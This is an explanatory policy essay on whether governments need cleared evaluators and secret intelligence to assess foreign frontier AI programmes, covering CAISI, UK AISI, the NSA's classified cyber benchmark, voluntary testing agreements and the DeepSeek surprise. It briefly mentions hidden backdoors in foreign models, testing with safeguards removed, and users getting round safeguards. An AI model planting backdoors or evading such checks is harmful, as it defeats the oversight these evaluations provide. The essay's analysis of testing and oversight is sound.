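# Whether governments need classified capacity to assess foreign frontier AI programmes

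## Domestic models, released foreign models and closed foreign programmes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Governments now treat the models' abilities as a matter of national security, mainly because the newest can find and exploit flaws in software. A government therefore has reason to ask how capable a rival country's AI is and how to find out. IFP, a Washington think tank, lists questions facing American policymakers that include how far US laboratories lead Chinese ones, what that lead means for export controls, and whether foreign models contain backdoors, which are hidden flaws an attacker could use later.

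A government can test a domestic model if its maker hands it over, and a foreign model if its maker has released it. It cannot test a model that a foreign company or army keeps to itself, so it has to assess the whole programme: the unreleased models, the computing power, people and methods behind them, and their uses. People who disagree about whether governments need security-cleared evaluators may be thinking of different tasks, with some picturing tests of available models and others assessments of closed programmes.

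| Task | Who holds the model | Does the owner consent? | What evidence exists | What would have to be secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a domestic model before release (example: Anthropic's Mythos Preview) | The developer, which lets testers in | Yes, and it can refuse | Test results, plus whatever the developer discloses | The developer's trade secrets; some test questions and dangerous findings |
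| Testing a released foreign model (example: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) | The developer and, once it publishes the model, anyone with a copy | Testers need no special permission | Test results that outsiders can often repeat | Nothing about the model; perhaps some test questions |
| Assessing a closed foreign programme (example: a hypothetical unreleased model in a Chinese company or military laboratory) | The foreign company or state alone | No | Indirect signs, public and secret | Intelligence sources and methods, and any finding that would expose them |

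### Models that governments can test

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic was withholding a model, Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that a few US agencies nevertheless had access, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such access was routine for CAISI, which had conducted more than 40 evaluations before release, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

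An evaluation is a structured test, run on the model itself, of what the model can do or how it behaves. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Others are closer to exercises. "The Last Ones" asks a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports on a joint test that used both evaluations. The testers were Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, which is part of NIST.

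A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the testers set it up badly. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training, and it takes skilled labour. According to IFP, testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find the most effective arrangement, then read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether a failure came from a flawed question or a success from brute force.

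Testers can draw out a model's full abilities more easily when its owner helps. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes tested closed American models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide ability. An ordinary customer could not have run the same test, because the public versions keep those safeguards on. The institutes did not need this help from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. If a foreign model had stronger safeguards, testing it without the owner's help could be much harder.

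Whether a company consents to testing is a separate question from whether it is foreign. Anthropic's models are foreign to the British government, yet a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to two of them, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A government that tests by agreement sees what the company chooses to show it, even when the company is friendly.

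A foreign model becomes easier to assess once it is released, but how much easier depends on the kind of release. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour, by 27 July. Anyone can download, run and test a model whose weights have been published, which is called an open-weight model. A developer that keeps the weights can still offer the model through an online interface, but it can then record users' requests, filter the answers, alter the model or cut users off. Access can mean different things even for domestic models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) distinguishes using a model through a service that the company controls from running a version inside the government's own computing environment.

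CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the weights. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. Its overall cyber score was therefore based on ExploitBench alone, and NIST gave it a wider margin of error than the scores of other models, which were based on a larger and more varied set of tasks. Testers who have a full copy of the weights, rather than hosted access, can run the model as often as their computing resources allow, retrain it and remove its safeguards. They can also keep sensitive questions private, whereas a developer can read any question sent to its server.

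None of this needs secret intelligence. A government may still want to test a released model in a classified facility, for instance because its intelligence agencies intend to use the model there. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarises a US provision for such testing, which requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards for publicly available models in classified settings and ensure secure environments for evaluating them.

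### Programmes that governments cannot test

In one hypothetical case, a Chinese company has trained a model well beyond anything it has released. In another, a Chinese military laboratory has retrained a released model on its own hacking data. CAISI's work shows that American companies hold unreleased models, and it would be surprising if Chinese companies never did, but that is not evidence of how good such models are.

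Assessors cannot run the models of a closed foreign programme, so they rely on indirect evidence. Public evidence includes research papers, job advertisements, chip purchases, data centre construction and the quality of the models that the same developer has released. Secret evidence may come from intercepted communications, satellites or people inside the programme. An all-source assessment combines the public and secret evidence into a judgement, stated with a likelihood and a level of confidence. Readers usually cannot check this judgement the way a second laboratory can check a benchmark result by rerunning the test.

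Evaluation and assessment could overlap. If an intelligence agency obtained a copy of an unreleased foreign model, through theft or a defector, somebody would have to test it, almost certainly in secret, because publishing the scores would reveal to the owner that someone had a copy. This would be hard to do without cleared evaluators. It is unclear how often such a case would arise.

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, but it does not entitle the holder to see everything at that level. In the United States, agencies keep intelligence that could expose a source or a collection method in separate compartments, and a reader needs specific approval for each one. Staff handle this material in secured rooms and on separate computer networks. A model evaluator with a clearance but no approval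 for the relevant compartments might learn very little about a Chinese laboratory. Classified capacity therefore requires cleared staff, secure computing and legal access to intelligence.

The Director of National Intelligence is already the US government's lead for collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, including adversaries' models and their uses, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview of two presidential directives from June 2026. IFP would like CAISI to take part as well, by drawing on classified and unclassified information about how AI is used abroad and by helping to decide what intelligence to collect. The dispute is therefore less about whether intelligence agencies should study Chinese AI than about whether experts in model evaluation should join them, and where.

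### What exactly is secret

"Classified evaluation" can mean secrecy about the intelligence used, the test questions, the results, or the existence of the work. A body can decide separately whether to keep each of these secret.

Keeping intelligence secret protects its sources. An agency can publish a conclusion and withhold the evidence for it, but the conclusion itself can sometimes expose a source. If only a dozen people knew the date of a training run, publishing that date would suggest that one of them had disclosed it.

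Evaluators often keep test questions private because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, and a model that has already seen a question and its answer will score too well on it. CAISI and UK AISI used both public and private benchmarks to test Kimi K3. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to publish. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 went further by setting up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The scores help determine which models count as "covered frontier models" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the NSA would be making that decision "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He was objecting on behalf of American developers, who have to accept the label.

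Under the same order, the government can choose whether to tell developers how their models scored, according to Breaking Defense. In the same month, US Senator Budd wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings altogether (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If CAISI did receive such an instruction, it either lapsed or still allowed publication on foreign models. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month, and NIST also lists a CAISI publication on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

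The existence of the work is the hardest thing to discuss, because governments can partly hide it. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but according to Defense One he did not name the companies or disclose whether any had given the NSA an unreleased system. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports on dealings over encryption that were better hidden, and likens them to "a secret regulatory regime".

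These choices can be combined in any way. For Kimi K3, the institutes kept some test questions private but published the scores. The existence of the NSA's benchmarking process is public, but the questions are secret and the agency decides who receives the results. A body that read secret intelligence about a Chinese laboratory could likewise publish an unclassified summary or share its findings only with the president.

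### CAISI, UK AISI and AISC

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, with a mandate that IFP describes as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments. It leads unclassified evaluations, assesses American and adversary systems, and coordinates with the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

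Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, some months after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had visited him in Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech, although the minister responsible also said that its work would not change. The institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since a reorganisation in July 2026 (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

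The NSA's outgoing director announced the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC) in September 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Although AISC is part of a spy agency, its stated purpose in NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* is defensive. It helps US national security systems and defence contractors adopt AI securely, which is different from measuring what a Chinese laboratory has built. AISC does work with CAISI on evaluations, Horizon reports.

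The longer titles on the two American pages are recent. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). This is presumably why CAISI now appears as CAISSI and AISC as SISC. The older abbreviations are still more familiar.

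### Useful or necessary

It is fairly easy to accept that classified capacity would be useful. Reliable secret evidence about a rival's laboratory adds something to the public record, and a person who has spent years testing models would probably notice things in it that a general analyst would miss. The claim that governments *need* such a capacity is much stronger. It seems to require all of the following:

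- Some decision that the government faces turns on facts about a closed foreign programme.
- Public evidence and tests of released models leave those facts too uncertain for the decision.
- Secret intelligence can actually reduce the uncertainty.
- Intelligence analysts cannot make good use of that intelligence unless cleared model evaluators work with them.

A sceptic has to reject only one of these claims. For example, a sceptic could agree that the United States should spy on Chinese AI laboratories and still think that the intelligence agencies and an open testing institute, working separately, are enough.

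The answer may also depend on the decision. A government choosing how strictly to limit chip exports may need only a rough estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, which released models provide. The score of a foreign laboratory's last public model is a much weaker guide to whether the government's military networks would withstand a hacking model that the laboratory has never released.

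## How voluntary testing agreements work and where they stop

Under a voluntary testing agreement, an AI company chooses to give a government body access to its models, often before release. CAISI signed the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated the two earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson calls the renegotiated documents memoranda of understanding.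 Such memoranda record what each side intends to do, and usually neither side can sue if the other does not do it.

### A test from start to finish

CAISI cannot demand a model, so a test starts only when a company decides to hand one over, possibly before finishing or announcing it. In return, specialists examine the model for free, and the company has a chance to fix faults before attackers find them.

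The company then has to choose which version to supply. CAISI said in its May announcement that developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out whether the safeguards work, which can matter just as much. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the concern was that users could get round the safeguards, according to Gold's CNN report on Washington's attempts to oversee AI, *It feels like early COVID*.

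CAISI has roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, Gold reports, which is very little for an office that covers hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It borrows expertise through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. Evaluators from these agencies can join a test and give feedback. Some of what they know is secret, such as the correct answers needed to test whether a model gives accurate advice on building a nuclear weapon. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave CNN another example of a risk that only a government can measure well: "whether AI models know and might leak classified information".

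The agreements already allow testing in classified settings. The company volunteers its model, but the government can restrict who sees the work, so a company can consent to a test whose questions it will never read. Classified testing also means that cleared staff and secure computing, two parts of what a classified capacity needs, already exist in some form for domestic models. The agreements do little to supply another part, intelligence on foreign laboratories, because testing a consenting company's model does not require it.

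After the test, the testers share their findings with the developer, which can retrain the model, strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or do nothing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department's action in June, and Transformer concludes that the test results had little influence on the decision.

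Companies publish some of this feedback in the safety documents they release with new models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. The difference could be due to resources, since UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. It could also be due to what each institute lets companies publish, so it is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's tests.

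The public learns little else. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations does not show which models did badly or at what. A few days after CAISI announced the three new agreements, it deleted the announcement at the White House's request. Gold's sources said the White House thought the announcement would conflict with a coming executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the June halt to CAISI's public reports was meant to last while agencies carried out that order. Transformer's sources said CAISI kept testing throughout. But Gold reports that the White House had also barred CAISI from meetings between agencies, which probably made its work harder because it relies on other agencies' experts.

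### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models. The full text is in the Federal Register.

The section first gives several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The wording is slightly unclear on whether the NSA director sets the threshold, judges individual models, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that nobody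 outside the process could catch a mistake. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult on the determination.

The benchmark is also narrower than CAISI's work. It covers hacking, whereas NIST lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among CAISI's concerns as well.

The section calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does, although some reports describe the period as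 30 days before publication. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Breaking Defense reports that Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, and that his adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

Finally, the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

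| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? | What the government has made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a "covered frontier model" | NSA director | No | That the category exists, but not the threshold |
| Giving the government early access | Developer | Yes | The 30-day limit, but not the detailed terms |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | Yes | No list and no criteria |
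| Releasing the model | Developer | Section 3 requires no permit | The text of the section; other laws still apply |

### How voluntary the review is

Trump's order does not require American companies to submit their models for review, although some reports say it does. That idea may go back to early May, when, as Axios noted, reports said the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was still pressing Meta to join three weeks after Trump signed the order, which would have been unnecessary if joining were compulsory.

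A developer that declines to give access can still receive the label. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the order does not define advanced cyber capabilities and sets no deadlines for the government to reply. The order also does not explain how the government would obtain a model whose developer declines to take part. Once such a model is on sale, the NSA could presumably test the public version, with its safeguards still on.

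A better argument is that the review is voluntary in name but not in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a "de facto involuntary" system.

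OpenAI seems to have had a reason to agree after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Still, the government used export control law against Anthropic, and Section 3 neither grants nor removes that power. WSGR Data Advisor had pointed out this gap and suggested that a model labelled "covered" would be a strong candidate for such controls. According to Gold, all the models involved did eventually reach the public. It is probably fairest to say that companies may legally refuse a review, but that refusing could be expensive.

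This pressure does not extend far beyond American companies. The US government can threaten Anthropic's sales, and it can restrict a Chinese company's chip purchases. But it is hard to imagine the Chinese company handing over an unreleased model in exchange for looser restrictions, or the Chinese government allowing it.

### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). They went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Those companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies will see the details, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported.

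The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. When Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) raised this, a White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. If the framework is not published, some of the companies it is meant for that were not at the August meeting might stay out because they do not know what they would be joining. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found this concern in the industry.

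Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the earlier agreements are a fair guide to what happens under it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, which organisations are trusted partners, or how it treats open-weight models. Axios' sources said that open-source models came up at the August meeting but did not elaborate. The treatment of open-weight models matters for foreign AI because a Chinese developer that publishes its weights does not need an American framework to reach American users.

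The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. There is no sign that the White House had released the framework by early December. The administration was also still changing who oversees the testing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

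Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI's access to American models could depend on the US government as well as on the companies. When Axios asked about the framework in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

### What carries over to foreign programmes

A domestic test has a fairly narrow purpose, which is to establish whether a model can do something dangerous and whether anyone should act before its release. An assessment of a foreign programme is meant to establish how far a rival has got, how quickly it is moving and what it intends to do. Even a perfect test of a Chinese military model would not show what its owner intends to do, because the model's weights do not contain that information.

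The owner's incentives also differ. An American company may want its model to fall below the NSA's threshold, so it could submit an early version or fail to mention a more effective way of running it. But testers can compare the released model with the one they received, and a company that misled them would risk its relationship with a government that can interrupt its sales. A foreign laboratory has no such relationship to protect. It might hide a strong model to avoid provoking tighter chip controls, or exaggerate a weak one to impress investors or its own government. Assessors therefore have to consider first whether somebody wanted them to see the evidence, and then what it implies about the model.

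Some of the domestic work is still useful for foreign models. Section 3 directs agencies to assess "AI models" and does not limit this to American ones, so the NSA could run its classified benchmark on a Chinese open-weight model. The "covered" label would have little practical effect on a Chinese developer, but the score would put its model on the same scale as unreleased American ones, which no public comparison can do.

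The NSA would have to run the model on its own computers to keep the developer from seeing the questions. It could therefore use the benchmark on foreign models whose weights the US government has, but on few others.

Domestic tests can also help analysts judge what foreign models are capable of. Suppose that CAISI has tested several American models and that the developers have disclosed how much computing power they used to train each one. An analyst could then estimate the computing power used to train a Chinese model and look at what American developers achieved with a similar amount. Similarly, if an American laboratory has tried a new training technique and CAISI has measured how much it helped, analysts can learn more from evidence that a Chinese laboratory is using it.

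The yardstick may not be very precise. In an invented example, American models trained with one unit of computing power complete 12 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds eight steps. Analysts think a Chinese laboratory used between 0.3 and 3 units, which would put its model at roughly 8 to 16 steps. If the laboratory could also get anywhere from a third as much to three times as much out of each unit as American developers do, the range widens to about 4 to 20 steps, from barely starting the attack to completing most of it.

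Better intelligence on the number of chips would narrow the range, as would better knowledge of the laboratory's methods. More tests of American models would improve the estimate of how ability rises with computing power, but would not reduce the uncertainty about the Chinese inputs. The example also assumes that Chinese models follow the American pattern. They may not, particularly if the laboratory used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Distillation could let a laboratory reach a given score with much less computing power.

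There may also be legal limits on this use of test results. Section 3 makes the government's access to covered models subject to confidentiality, intellectual property, "use" and nondisclosure requirements. These may or may not stop CAISI or the NSA from passing a company's results, or details of how it trained its model, to analysts who study China. Outsiders cannot tell, because the detailed terms are in the unpublished framework.

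Neither the benchmark nor the yardstick can replace access to a model that a foreign laboratory is withholding. Testing the laboratory's latest public model shows the minimum it can do, and the yardstick gives a plausible range for what it might have built since. For example, in the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, testing Anthropic's public models would not have shown a foreign government Mythos's hacking ability, which later alarmed Washington. The government would have needed Mythos itself or a source who had seen its test results.

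## The case for a classified capacity

Supporters of a classified capacity usually argue for parts of it, such as more spying on Chinese laboratories or a larger role for CAISI. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Important government decisions depend on what a foreign programme can do.
2. Part of the decisive evidence is not public.
3. Making sense of that evidence takes people who also know how to test models.
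4. Secret evidence and testing skill can come together only among cleared staff on secure systems.
5. Companies and universities cannot do this work themselves.

### Decisions that turn on a rival's progress

A common measure of a rival's progress is the capability lag, the time between the leading country's models reaching a given level of measured ability and the rival's models reaching it. The US government might act quite differently if it believed China was two months behind rather than twelve.

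| Decision | Rival two months behind | Rival twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Patching critical systems | Order emergency fixes for power, water and hospital systems, accept some outages, and disconnect equipment that operators cannot fix in time | Let operators test each fix before installing it, and replace old equipment through normal budgets |
| Chip export controls | Look for smuggling, rented computing power abroad and distillation; expect little soon from slow measures such as limits on chipmaking equipment | Keep the current limits, invest in the slow measures, and perhaps trade access to older chips for something else |
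| Negotiation | Seek limits on both sides quickly, with some means of checking them, because neither side has much of a lead to give up | Ask for more in return for slowing down, or spend part of the lead on safety work without a deal |

Patching is probably the clearest example. Suppose an American model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations, and operators need 90 days to fix them. A rival that reaches the same ability in 60 days has a month to attack. If it needs a year, the operators have nine months to spare.

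An estimate has to be fairly precise to change this plan, though. If analysts can only place the lag between two and twelve months, a cautious government will prepare for two, as it might well have done without an estimate. Secret evidence would help if it ruled out a short lag, sparing the operators an emergency, or revealed one that nobody expected.

For export controls, the cause of the lag may matter more than its length. Stricter enforcement would help if a Chinese laboratory is only two months behind because it smuggled in chips, but it might achieve little if the laboratory's researchers found a way to need fewer chips. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, an analyst interviewed by Fortune (2025) expected the White House to keep the controls despite the narrow gap, particularly because DeepSeek had publicly admitted that access to chips was its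 biggest bottleneck.

In a negotiation, each side's beliefs about the gap in AI capability matter as well as the gap itself. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Chinese officials "realize there is a gap in capability" and seem more willing to discuss limits on AI than on nuclear arms. If those officials came to think the gap had closed, they might lose interest, whatever the models' actual scores. Intelligence agencies routinely work to find out what officials in Beijing believe, and they don't need skill in testing models to do it.

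### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A laboratory that does not release a model usually withholds its test results too. Outsiders may see a data centre being built without learning how its computing power is divided between training the next model and serving customers. Military work is even harder to follow. An older report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that China's lack of openness about military AI "could someday lead to strategic surprise", according to the South China Morning Post.

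*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a physical reason to expect surprises. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and leaves traces of radiation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would need computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have. Brookings points out that data centres are costly to conceal, but an analyst cannot tell from a satellite photograph what a data centre's chips are computing.

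The public record is richer than one might expect, even on the Chinese military. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024 to identify its priorities for AI in command, surveillance, targeting and related fields. According to The Washington Times (2025), Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project published a report giving the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of China's 207 AI data centres.

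These sources have limits. A request for proposals shows what an army wants to buy, but the army may never get a working system. A list of data centres gives an upper limit on the computing power available at those sites, but it doesn't show how good the models trained there are. Some relevant evidence is therefore probably secret. Whether that evidence is decisive depends on the decision being made and on whether an agency can obtain it.

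### Why model testers might have to read it

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency intercepts a message in which a Chinese engineer says that an unreleased model has completed a difficult simulated cyberattack. A general analyst might report that the laboratory can now automate such attacks. A professional model tester would first ask how many attempts the model needed. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100, so the engineer's claim could be true even if the model is unreliable. The tester would also ask whether a person had helped the model and whether the exercise had appeared in its training data.

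The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends something similar in a report on AI that automates AI research. It wants intelligence agencies to hire private AI specialists on contract to help them better understand what they collect on Chinese AI. It would also give China technology analysts in several agencies access to the raw intercepts and reports from human sources, so they could warn of imminent dangers, evasion of chip controls and broken promises about risk management.

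That proposal supports the premise that analysts need technical help, but it would bring the specialists to the intelligence, so CAISI or another testing body would not need to receive it. The two arrangements might work equally well for a single intercepted message. They would differ more if the specialists had to stay current by testing new American models every month, which CAISI's staff already do.

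The premise about cleared staff and secure systems is partly true by definition, because the law bars uncleared people from reading classified intelligence. An agency can get round this to some extent by asking outside experts a general question, such as how capable a model might be if its developer had 50,000 chips for three months. But a good question often has to include secret information. If the agency asks about an unusual training method that only one laboratory uses, the expert may be able to guess which laboratory the agency has penetrated.

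The shortage of secure computing infrastructure is a more practical obstacle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (March 2026) that such infrastructure "barely exists". Its example is US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much AI computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centres built that year often had tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips.

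Even 28 chips are enough for some of the work. At 80 gigabytes of memory each, 28 H100s hold about 2,240 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so two copies would fit with a little working space left over. Evaluators could run a stolen model of that size and ask it questions. They would struggle to run hundreds of long simulated attacks, or to retrain the model to find out what it can do at its best. Reading intercepted messages about a model that nobody has stolen requires almost no computing power.

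### The argument that only the federal government can do it

The America First Policy Institute is the most direct about who should do this work. It says only the federal government "can and should" comprehensively test AI for abilities that matter to national security, evaluate foreign AI, and coordinate classified threat assessments across agencies.

Its proposal would turn CAISI into, among other things, a "frontier analysis unit". American companies would send CAISI voluntary, confidential reports on where they think AI development and competition are heading. CAISI would help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect about AI in adversary countries and combine the results. It would send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to recipients including the Director of National Intelligence, cabinet secretaries and leaders of the relevant congressional committees. Part of this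 is already policy, since the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told CAISI to work with other agencies on collecting intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects.

The institute's argument about coordination is strong. A university cannot tell the NSA what to intercept, and OpenAI cannot combine a CIA source's report with a satellite photograph. Companies also have their own interests. An American developer that wants lighter regulation benefits if Washington thinks China is close behind, while one seeking investment benefits if the gap looks wide. Officials can learn from these companies but have reason to want a second opinion.

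The claim about evaluating foreign AI is much weaker, because anyone can test an open-weight model. As its example of a missed trend, the institute says the government failed to foresee AI's growing demand for electricity, which even a small office like Epoch AI, a private research group, could have predicted years ahead from public data. That is a good argument for having government analysts who understand AI, but not for giving them secret intelligence. Most of the proposed quarterly report presumably doesn't depend on secret material either, if that material fits in an annex.

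Companies also hold some evidence that the agencies lack. When a Chinese developer distils an American model, the American company can search its own records for suspicious requests. The America First Policy Institute says the intelligence agencies have the authority to monitor and disrupt such operations, but lack a clear motivation or frequent contact with industry. Sharing that evidence might require some company staff to hold security clearances, which is a smaller change than creating a new government body.

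### What officials foresaw before DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek claimed that it beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. The Cipher Brief reported that Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% and that the White House said the National Security Council was reviewing the implications. There is little evidence that American intelligence had failed.

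Some officials had received a reasonable forecast of when a competitor would catch up with OpenAI, but OpenAI, at least, had not expected that competitor to be Chinese. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff told officials from the National Security Council and the Energy Department, among others, that they thought the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the surprise was that the first laboratory to do so "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab".

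The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reviews what the intelligence agencies might have known about DeepSeek, but acknowledges that this is hard to establish because so much of their work is classified. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised, and the article infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to provide a warning.

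That inference may be right, but other explanations fit. The agencies could have missed DeepSeek altogether, noticed it but misjudged its importance, or written a warning that senior officials did not read. If they missed it, they needed to watch more companies. If senior officials did not read the warning, the agencies needed better access to them. Cleared model evaluators would have helped mainly if the agencies had misjudged DeepSeek's importance.

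Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence, is more confident that there was a failure. In a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), she says that R1 surprised the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. She does not explain how she knows what the CIA expected. She also heard from the faculty a few weeks after the release, when hindsight may have affected their memory of what they had expected.

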